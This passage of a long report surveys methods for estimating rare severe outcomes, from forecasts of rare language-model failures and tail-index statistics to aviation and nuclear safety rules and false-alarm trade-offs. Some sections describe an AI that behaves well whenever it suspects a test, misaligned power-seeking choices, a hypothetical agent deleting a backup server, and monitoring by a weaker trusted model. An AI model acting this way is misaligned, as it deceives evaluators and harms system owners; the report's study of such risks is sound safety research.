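The errors are measured in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. This seems at odds with the finding that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which is an advantage because a safety forecast is better too high than too low.

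Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a more flattering figure, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten of the actual value. It also reports an average error of 0.05 for forecasts of misaligned choices, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But developers most need a forecast when the test has found no prompt that makes the misaligned choice the more likely one. In those cases, Jones and colleagues found errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage.

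In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is dangerous. A developer who looked only for queries that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

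The forecasts were sensitive to which queries were in the test, and Jones and colleagues assumed that future queries would come from the same source. They extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. They argue that the longer range requires only slightly more extrapolation on the chart, but it is a much larger step if new kinds of failure appear along the way. For example, a failure triggered only by a very rare phrase would almost certainly not affect the ten highest scores.

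Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their importance-sampling estimates, and it agreed well with results on held-out queries. But the held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and it probably included other rewrites of the same questions.

### Working without the model's weights

Evaluators who can only send prompts to a model can approach a rare failure in steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) used this approach to estimate how often a model writes an excessively long answer, such as one of at least 20,000 tokens. The paper covered ten open-weight models and two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

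They send 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest answers. From these they generate 900 related prompts, rejecting any whose answers fall below the new minimum length. They then keep the top tenth again and repeat. If the target comes within reach after *m* such steps,

probability of the failure = 0.1^*m* × share of the final set that reaches the target

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the minimum length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching that length was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling would have produced about one such answer in that many. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

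In four comparisons with direct sampling, the averages from repeated runs fell within the margin of error. Eshra and colleagues did not check much lower probabilities and do not claim the same accuracy for them.

These probabilities also don't describe ordinary use. The researchers generate each 40-token prompt by picking random points in a smaller model's map of its vocabulary. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of extremely repetitive answers was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a controlled way to compare models, not as failure rates among real users.

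Long and repetitive answers waste money but are rarely dangerous. To use the method for catastrophic harm, an evaluator would need a severity score that rises gradually on the way to a catastrophe. Answer length rises gradually, but an AI agent may behave perfectly until it finds the password to a backup server and then delete everything. None of its earlier runs would score even slightly worse than the others, so the search could not tell which runs were closer to the catastrophe.

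### Estimating risk without finding a failure

The methods above rely on observing harmful answers or something close to them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. The Center argues that attackers may search harder than testers, and that a model with harmful aims may behave well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would probably still misjudge occasionally whether it was being tested. If evaluators could estimate how often, they could distinguish it from a harmless model even if no test had caught it.

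The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and the Center says that about three million samples, a million for each condition, would be enough to estimate it. That is optimistic, because a million samples have a 37% chance of missing any given condition. But even 100 million samples for each condition would be a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁸ that direct sampling needs.

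This estimate depends on the conditions being independent, as with the two pumps in a nuclear plant. If each of the other conditions held 10% of the time once the first one did, the probability would be 10⁻⁸, ten billion times higher than the estimate. The Center hopes to learn about such connections from the network's structure instead of assuming there are none.

It has achieved this for very simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. Its algorithm describes the distribution of the activations by its mean, its covariances and some measures of how far it departs from a bell curve. The algorithm then calculates how each layer changes this description, without running the network on any input.

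For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm was compared with 5,695 direct samples, which took about as much computation. Direct sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000.

Estimation is much harder for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make complicated relationships between activations important, most of which its algorithm ignores. The Center's *AlgZoo* describes a trained network with only 432 parameters for which matching the accuracy of random sampling would be a major research breakthrough. Leading language models have many billions of times as many parameters.

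Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling was more accurate on small language models than extrapolating from internal activations, and that both were better than direct sampling. The Center has since turned to simpler networks, as described in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

Even a perfect calculation would need a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply. The Center would have a weaker, trusted AI model examine each proposed action, giving it extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. The Center acknowledges that it does not yet know how to build a reliable detector. The calculated probability would omit any catastrophe the weaker model could not recognise.

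In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director estimates a roughly 10% chance that the Center will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, the Center has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The programme is a reasonable long-term bet, but it gives developers nothing they can use to assess a current model.

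### False signals in the shape of a tail

Some analysts estimate the shape of a tail directly from the highest scores. For values above a high threshold, a standard formula gives the probability that the excess is larger than *y*:

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale of the excesses, and the tail index ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rarer. A tail index of zero means that the probability falls exponentially, a positive one means a fatter tail, and a negative one means that the values have an upper limit. Losses whose chance of exceeding *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³ have a tail index of 1/3.

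Small errors in the tail index cause large errors in the forecast. The table shows how far above the threshold the most extreme of 200,000 answers would typically be if 5% of answers exceed it.

| Tail index | Distance above the threshold, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 15.1 |
| 0.686 | 807 |
| 0.971 | 7,884 |

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the last two values for the same language model, with and without noise added to its input, in a pilot with 2,000 prompts. Only 100 of those prompts produced scores above the threshold. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009, although the pilot's fit had passed a standard statistical test.

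Zhou's June study asked whether the tail index reveals differences between models that have the same mean score and the same average over the worst tenth of answers, which is the expected shortfall at 90%. Four open-weight models continued 30,000 text prompts each, and an automatic classifier scored their answers for toxicity. Before the main runs, Zhou set five conditions for comparing a pair of models:

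- their mean scores are practically equal
- their averages over the worst tenth are practically equal
- each has at least 500 scores above the threshold
- the formula fits those scores
- moving the threshold slightly changes the tail index by less than 0.05

A difference then counts only if it exceeds 0.10 and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

The fit test exposed a problem with the classifier's scores, which cannot exceed 1. The classifier gave a fictional threat, a rant about football and a quoted argument almost identical scores, all above 0.995. This clustering near the maximum distorted the tail index, much as saturation distorted the first magnitude estimate for the Tohoku earthquake. The original scores produced indexes from 0.9 to 1.2, which made the models appear to have very fat tails. Zhou then converted the scores into log odds, which have no upper limit. At a higher threshold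 where the formula fitted, the indexes fell to between −0.18 and 0.

The choice of threshold caused another false alarm. Zhou tried five thresholds, and at one of them a pair of models differed by 0.139 and met every condition except stability. The result did not hold at the neighbouring thresholds, so an analyst who reported only that one would have published a false finding.

None of the six pairs passed all the checks. This is weak evidence that the tails have the same shape, because only one pair was similar enough to compare in the final analysis. Its difference was 0.095, just below the minimum, and the rules would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Zhou also chose the final threshold after seeing the data, although the verdict was the same at all five thresholds. The study more convincingly demonstrates how easily an analyst can find a difference that isn't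 there.

### When an extrapolated tail deserves trust

Zhou recommends reporting the tail index over a range of thresholds, using log odds for classifier probabilities, and publishing the mean and the average of the worst cases alongside it. Analysts should also choose the sample size in advance. For tail indexes near zero, detecting a difference of Δ takes at least about

15.7 / Δ²

scores above the threshold for each model. A difference of 0.10 requires 1,570 such scores, or about 31,400 answers if the threshold is the top 5%. This is a minimum, since Zhou's stricter rules reliably detect only differences about one and a half times as large with that many scores.

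These results do not refute the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who assumed a particular shape instead of estimating it and checked their forecasts against actual outcomes. Such a check is the best reason to trust an extrapolation. A developer could make a forecast from 1,000 queries, check it on 100,000, and repeat this with different sets of 1,000. If the forecasts hold up, extending the line to ten million queries of the same kind is reasonable. There is much less reason to trust an extension to a billion queries, or to users who change their questions in response to the model's answers.

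The judge's false alarms must also be much rarer than the real failures, so people need to read the flagged answers before anyone extrapolates from them.

A high estimate is more useful than a low one because testers can check it. If a method gives a query a 28% chance of a harmful answer, ten direct samples will very probably contain at least one. At a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², a tester would need about 200 billion samples to expect one harmful answer. A developer should therefore not treat such a low estimate as proof that the model is safe.

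## Design choices that keep rare severe outcomes visible, and their costs

For the worst outcomes, some regulators set rules that don't depend on an estimated probability. Other institutions keep probabilities in the calculation but change what they publish or how they check it. Each of these choices requires more equipment or staff time, or produces more false alarms.

### The rule against single failures

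The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures on large aircraft by their effect and sets stricter requirements for the more severe grades.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
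| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | No |

The last column follows from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation now in force, under which each catastrophic failure condition "must not result from a single failure". Under the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), designers should assume that any single part will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability".

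If the failure of one part could bring down an aircraft, the rule forbids the design even when the part's calculated failure rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, ten times better than the numerical limit. One good reason is that nobody can check such a figure, because confirming even a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. As with other very small estimates, even a slight chance of a mistake in the calculation could outweigh the calculated rate. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours have the same calculated chance, 10⁻¹⁰, of both failing in a one-hour flight, but airlines can measure each part's failure rate in ordinary service.

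That design is weak where failures assumed to be independent are not, as with the two pumps in the reactor example. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. The rule also avoids the partition problem. A designer gains nothing by dividing a single failure into smaller categories, because the rule has no frequency threshold for the parts to fall below. The numerical limit applies to each condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each just within the limit, would have a total probability of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

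As an exception, designers may disregard a failure if any experienced person would agree that it simply would not happen, but the FAA doesn't let them use probabilities to argue this. Engine rotors that burst out of their casing are also an exception and fall under separate rules.

Duplicate parts add weight and expense. They also cause more minor faults, since two sensors are about twice as likely as one to include a faulty one. When the sensors disagree, the aircraft may have no way to identify the correct reading. The rule suits systems where engineers can add a second barrier, including the test environments for AI agents. In the incidents Anthropic described, one configuration error was enough to connect a model to other organisations' real systems.

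### When the severity grade is wrong

The ban on single failures applies only to conditions that the designer grades as catastrophic. MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, so a false reading from one sensor could trigger it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation and respond in time. It therefore graded such an activation as "major" rather than catastrophic, which meant that a single failure was allowed to cause it.

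False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), its review of the aircraft's return to service, lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue.

Boeing's assumption was plausible. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the automatic adjustment. But a rule that ignores probability relies entirely on the severity grade, and this grade included an unstated assumption about how likely the pilots were to react as expected. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks designers to consider what happens if the crew does nothing or responds late.

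### Limits that good results elsewhere cannot offset

Aircraft systems must meet all of the FAA's requirements, so a large margin on one doesn't make up for missing another. For example, some catastrophes require one hidden failure, which nobody notices when it occurs, and one further failure. The FAA limits the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Once it has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

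| Probability of the hidden failure | Probability of the second failure per flight hour | Product | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | No |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | No |

All three designs have the same overall probability, so an indicator that showed only that figure would be the same for all three. But with the first design, one flight in ten would depend entirely on the second part. Even for the middle design, the manufacturer must also show that adding protection is impractical.

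The FAA applies similar reasoning to averages over time. A failure that matters only during the last ten minutes of a five-hour flight would look 30 times less likely per hour if an analyst averaged its probability over the whole flight. In its guidance, the FAA tells analysts to apply the limit to the period in which the failure matters.

Nuclear regulators also limit the frequency of accidents according to their severity. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit line, reproduced by the IAEA, that sets a maximum frequency for each size of radioactive release. A plant with very few small releases gets no extra allowance for large ones. Many separate accidents could each stay below the line even if their combined frequency exceeds it. To avoid this partition problem, an analyst should compare the line with the total frequency of all releases of at least a given size.

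The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two health objectives, which Fiely and colleagues quote in their argument for less screening work. The first limits deaths soon after a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk that people nearby already face from other accidents, and the second limits cancer deaths to 0.1% of their existing cancer risk. Because the limits are separate, fewer cancers can't make up for more immediate deaths, but each limit still averages over individuals. If the ordinary risk of a fatal accident is 5 in 10,000 a year, the first objective would allow an accident that killed everyone nearby to happen once in two million years, whether that meant 1,000 people or 100,000.

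An AI safety scorecard could set a minimum score for each area, so that a developer with three scores of 90 and one of 2 would fail. Expected shortfall in banking and severity-first priorities in car making serve a similar purpose but leave more room for trade-offs.

The drawback is that one noisy measurement can decide the result. If a developer is safe in six areas but each area's test has an independent 2% chance of wrongly putting it below the minimum, the developer has an 11% chance of failing at least one test.

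### Publishing the omitted risk next to the indicator

If a plant's risk assessment leaves out some hazards, IAEA guidance requires a separate demonstration that those hazards don't threaten compliance with the plant's safety goals. An analyst who has done this work can publish the result with little extra effort.

Fiely and colleagues' rough estimates for meteorites and solar flares add up to about 4% of the AP1000's total core damage frequency. Publishing that figure next to the total, with a note that it largely excludes global impacts, would make much of the more detailed screening work unnecessary.

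Keeping the two figures separate is better than adding them. Rough estimates are often deliberately pessimistic, and the IAEA warns that mixing them with realistic ones can distort which hazards appear to matter. Adding the figures also hides small contributors. In the IAEA's example, adding a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year to one of 10⁻⁴ gives 1.001 × 10⁻⁴, which is practically the same as 10⁻⁴. Yet if the rarer accident killed 10,000 times as many people, it would account for 91% of the expected deaths.

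The obvious cost is that someone has to estimate the very hazards that the screen was meant to save them from studying. Often an upper limit is enough. If a screen has removed 50 hazards, each with a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year and none able to kill more than 10,000 people, the omitted risk is at most

50 × 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 = 0.5 expected deaths a year

The 50 hazards need no further study if the published indicator represents 200 expected deaths a year, but they deserve a closer look if it represents only one. Neither figure includes dangers that nobody has thought of.

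### Keeping flagged data and reporting the count

NASA could recover its low ozone readings because the software had flagged them instead of deleting them. Even when data is kept, readers need to know how much of it was excluded from the published figure.

Reporting only the number of excluded cases can also mislead. In the example of 10,000 test runs, "1 run excluded" suggests a careful laboratory and a clean dataset, but readers would have reason to ask what happened if they knew that run recorded 100,000 units of harm. A useful report therefore includes the number of excluded cases, the reasons for excluding them and the worst value among them.

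In the earlier satellite example, checking all 5,050 flags at five minutes each would take about 420 hours a year. Checking a random tenth would take 42 hours and would probably include about five of the 50 real cases, enough to show that real cases are occurring.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a similar treatment of doubtful cases in AI evaluations. In its 18 test items, a model has to work out whether text is an instruction or only a quotation. Graders record task success, policy compliance, visible safety risk and several other judgements separately, and an item may stay unresolved. Reynolds treats disagreement between graders as a possible sign of a faulty item or grading procedure, whereas many evaluations would average it away. Readers get several results instead of one score, and Reynolds does not intend them for ranking AI developers.

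### Inserting a known severe case

An organisation can test an indicator by adding a severe case to a copy of the raw data, rerunning every step and checking whether the indicator changes. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records how many the screeners spot.

A risk assessment has to include the severe case from the start. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator, it reproduced the tail-surface movement that MCAS would cause, but not the faulty sensor reading. The simulator pilots therefore did not experience the warnings that the faulty reading set off on the real flights, which included a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews on the real flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

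Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a test of this kind. In Reynolds's pilot study, a judge model graded 54 answers from AI models. Its agreement with Reynolds's own labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1%, depending on the type of judgement, but it agreed on none of the answers that Reynolds had labelled as a safety risk, even though it could see the expected behaviour for each item. The study is small and one person wrote the labels, so it is weak evidence of how often judge models fail, but it shows that a judge can agree with most labels while missing every safety risk.

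One inserted case is also weak evidence. An indicator that responds to 20 out of 20 varied cases could miss up to 14% of similar ones, by the same reasoning as for clean safety tests. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row. The organisation must keep its invented cases out of the published data, and it can insert only the kinds of disaster somebody has imagined.

### A screen, a cap and a median

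Suppose a country tracks 100 hazards, each of which kills ten people once in ten years. Each therefore causes one expected death a year. The country's risk indicator has three filters:

- a screen that removes hazards with a frequency below 1 in 1,000 a year
- a cap of 1,000 on the deaths from one event
- a median of the expected deaths a year from the remaining hazards

An analyst now adds a hazard that would kill ten million people once in 10,000 years. It accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as all the other hazards combined.

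| Version of the indicator | Before the insertion | After the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Without the screen | 1 | 1 |
| Without the cap | 1 | 1 |
| Mean instead of median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean instead of median, without the screen | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mean instead of median, without the screen or the cap | 1 | 10.9 |
| Original, with the omitted risk next to it | 1 (omitted: 0) | 1 (omitted: 1,000) |

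Removing any one filter changes nothing, because the other two still hide the new hazard. An analyst who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were harmless. Removing both the screen and the median makes the indicator worse, because the remaining cap reduces the new hazard to 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths, so adding the worst danger in the country lowers the average.

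Publishing the omitted risk is the only single change in the table that restores the signal, provided that the analyst calculates it from the raw data, before applying the screen and the cap. Removing all three filters would also work, but one typing error could then multiply the headline figure by ten. If the omitted risk were published separately, the same error would appear there, and an analyst could investigate it while the main indicator stayed stable.

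The analyst can find where the case disappears by following it through each step. The screen removes it. If the analyst exempts it from the screen, the cap reduces it to 0.1. If the cap is lifted too, the median still doesn't reflect it.

### 200 indicators and 24 false alarms

The main objection to sensitive indicators is that they raise false alarms, and that people learn to ignore them. Suppose an agency checks 200 indicators every month, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The expected number a year is

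200 × 12 × 0.01 = 24

If the indicators are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in a given month. Suppose also that a real danger arises once in ten years and that the indicators detect it 90% of the time. Over ten years, the agency would expect 240 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 270 would be real.

This is a serious problem if every alarm goes straight to the public. If people came to act on only one alarm in ten, a system that detected 90% of dangers would lead to action on 9% of them. A system that detected half as many dangers but that everybody trusted would protect people better.

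The agency could raise the threshold until each check has only a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, or about one false alarm every four years. But if the readings follow a normal distribution, this would cut the share of real dangers it catches from 90% to about 45%. Confirming each alarm with a second, independent check of the same quality would reduce false alarms just as much and still catch 81% of real dangers. The second check has to use different data, since a faulty source could trigger the same alarm twice. It also delays the warning, which can be dangerous, as the late upgrades to the Tohoku tsunami warnings showed.

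Even if only one alarm in 270 is real, each can still be worth investigating. If a prompt response to a real alarm would prevent a loss of $10 billion, it is worth spending up to about $37 million on each alarm. That easily covers an analyst's time but not the cost of evacuating a large city, so the first response should be a closer look, followed by a public warning only if the alarm still appears real.

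After the 737 MAX accidents, the NTSB observed that several alerts at once can increase pilots' workload, and it recommended tools to make failure warnings clearer and show which matter most. Facing simultaneous alerts in an emergency is different from losing trust in alarms after years of false ones, but both problems are reasons to combine related alarms and rank them by severity.

Publishing the omitted risk or the number of flagged cases does not by itself trigger an alarm, so an organisation worried about false alarms can start with these two measures.

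### Tetlock and Taleb on missed events and false alarms

How many false alarms to accept is also at issue in the dispute between Tetlock's and Taleb's groups over forecasting tournaments. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, used COVID-19 to argue against relying on a single best estimate for quantities with fat tails. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that tournaments and warnings about extreme events complement each other, because anyone who issues warnings has to trade missed events against false alarms. They illustrated this with hypothetical figures based loosely on past tournaments:

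| Share of real events caught | False-alarm rate of superforecasters | False-alarm rate of ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms while catching the same share of events. How many events a society should try to catch is a value judgement, which Tetlock and colleagues leave to policymakers. According to them, Taleb's side would choose a point near the bottom of the table.

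The choice would be hard in practice. With 200 indicators and this level of skill, catching 99% of real events would produce 2,160 false alarms a year, while holding the false-alarm rate to 1% would catch only about 9% of real events.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected this framing. The language of false positives suits medicine, they argued, but not risk and insurance. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and has no fire has not responded to a false alarm. Their mathematical point, which Taleb had developed in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), is that the probability of passing a threshold reveals little about the harm beyond it. If *P*ₓ is the probability that harm exceeds *x*, the expected harm from all outcomes above a threshold *K* is

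*K* × *P*ₖ + ∫ *P*ₓ d*x*, with *x* running from *K* to infinity

The first term would be the whole expectation if every such outcome did exactly *K* units of harm. The second term adds the expected harm beyond *K*. If *P*ₓ falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α and α is above 1, the second term is 1/(α − 1) times the first. It is half as large when α is 3 and ten times as large when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the second term is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both pandemics and wars. Real death tolls can't exceed the world's population, so the true expectation is finite, but with α that low it depends mostly on the largest events.

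A small error in probability can also mean a large error in size. Suppose a planner uses the death toll that 1% of wars exceed, but the right probability is 0.5%. The correct death toll is 1.26 times as high if α is 3, and four times as high if α is 0.5.

Tetlock's side lacks evidence about tail outcomes. The tournaments used questions about outcomes that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for tail risks, and they expect the benefit to shrink as events become rarer. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a later study, partly supports them. Experts forecasting nuclear proliferation raised fewer false alarms than non-experts when both groups caught the same share of events, but experts had no such consistent advantage on border changes. The Forecasting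 Research Institute found that short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, but this does not settle the matter because the long-run outcomes are still unknown.

Taleb's side has trouble explaining how to choose which dangers deserve precaution. Tetlock and colleagues object that if a frightening story were enough, anyone could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues limit their argument to systemic risks from processes that multiply, such as contagion. But deciding whether a new technology could start such a process still requires estimating a probability. Precautions, like homeowner's insurance, also cost money, and nobody can afford to take them against every danger.

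Each side chose an example that favours its own view. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. If preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss, it is worthwhile above a probability of 5%. At those figures, the rise from 1% to 10% would justify preparing, while the change from 15% to 17% would not affect the decision because preparation was already worthwhile. A better estimate is therefore valuable when it could change the decision.

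The two sides disagree less about measurement than their tone suggests. Taleb and colleagues want the whole distribution of outcomes, especially the shape of its tail. Tetlock and colleagues agree that assessing a war that could kill millions requires forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, scored by a rule such as the log score. An indicator for wars or pandemics should therefore show the probability of each of several death tolls, up to the largest possible.

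### Comparing the choices

In the table, "evidence" means someone has observed the loss or the remedy in real data or a real accident, and "argument" means the case rests on reasoning or calculation. No study described here compares decisions made with and without these designs, so even the entries marked "evidence" don't show how many disasters a design would prevent.

| Design choice | What it preserves | Main cost | Where it fits | Basis |
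|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single failure may be catastrophic | Catastrophes whose estimated probability is too low to check | Duplicate parts, and reliance on the severity grade | AI evaluations of safeguards, and dashboards for engineered systems; not forecasts | Argument, with evidence from the 737 MAX of how it can fail |
| Limits that nothing can offset | A disastrous result in one area | One noisy measurement can decide the outcome | Hazard dashboards and AI evaluations; rarely forecasts | Argument |
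| Omitted risk next to the indicator | Known hazards that filters removed | Rough estimates of hazards nobody has modelled | All three | Evidence that omissions can be large; argument that publishing them helps |
| Flagged data kept, with a count and the worst value | Real extremes that look like errors | Reviewers' time | All three | Evidence from individual cases, such as the ozone readings |
| Inserted severe cases | Knowledge of what the filters hide | Staff time, and coverage only of imagined disasters | Hazard dashboards and AI evaluations; for forecasts, only the step that combines them | Evidence from one small pilot and one accident investigation |
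| Second independent check before a public alarm | Users' trust in alarms | Delay, and some missed events | Hazard dashboards and AI evaluations; forecasts used as warnings | Argument |
| Probabilities for several levels of harm | The difference between a bad outcome and an extreme one | More questions, and few outcomes to check the answers against | Forecasts and hazard dashboards; AI evaluations that measure severity | Argument |
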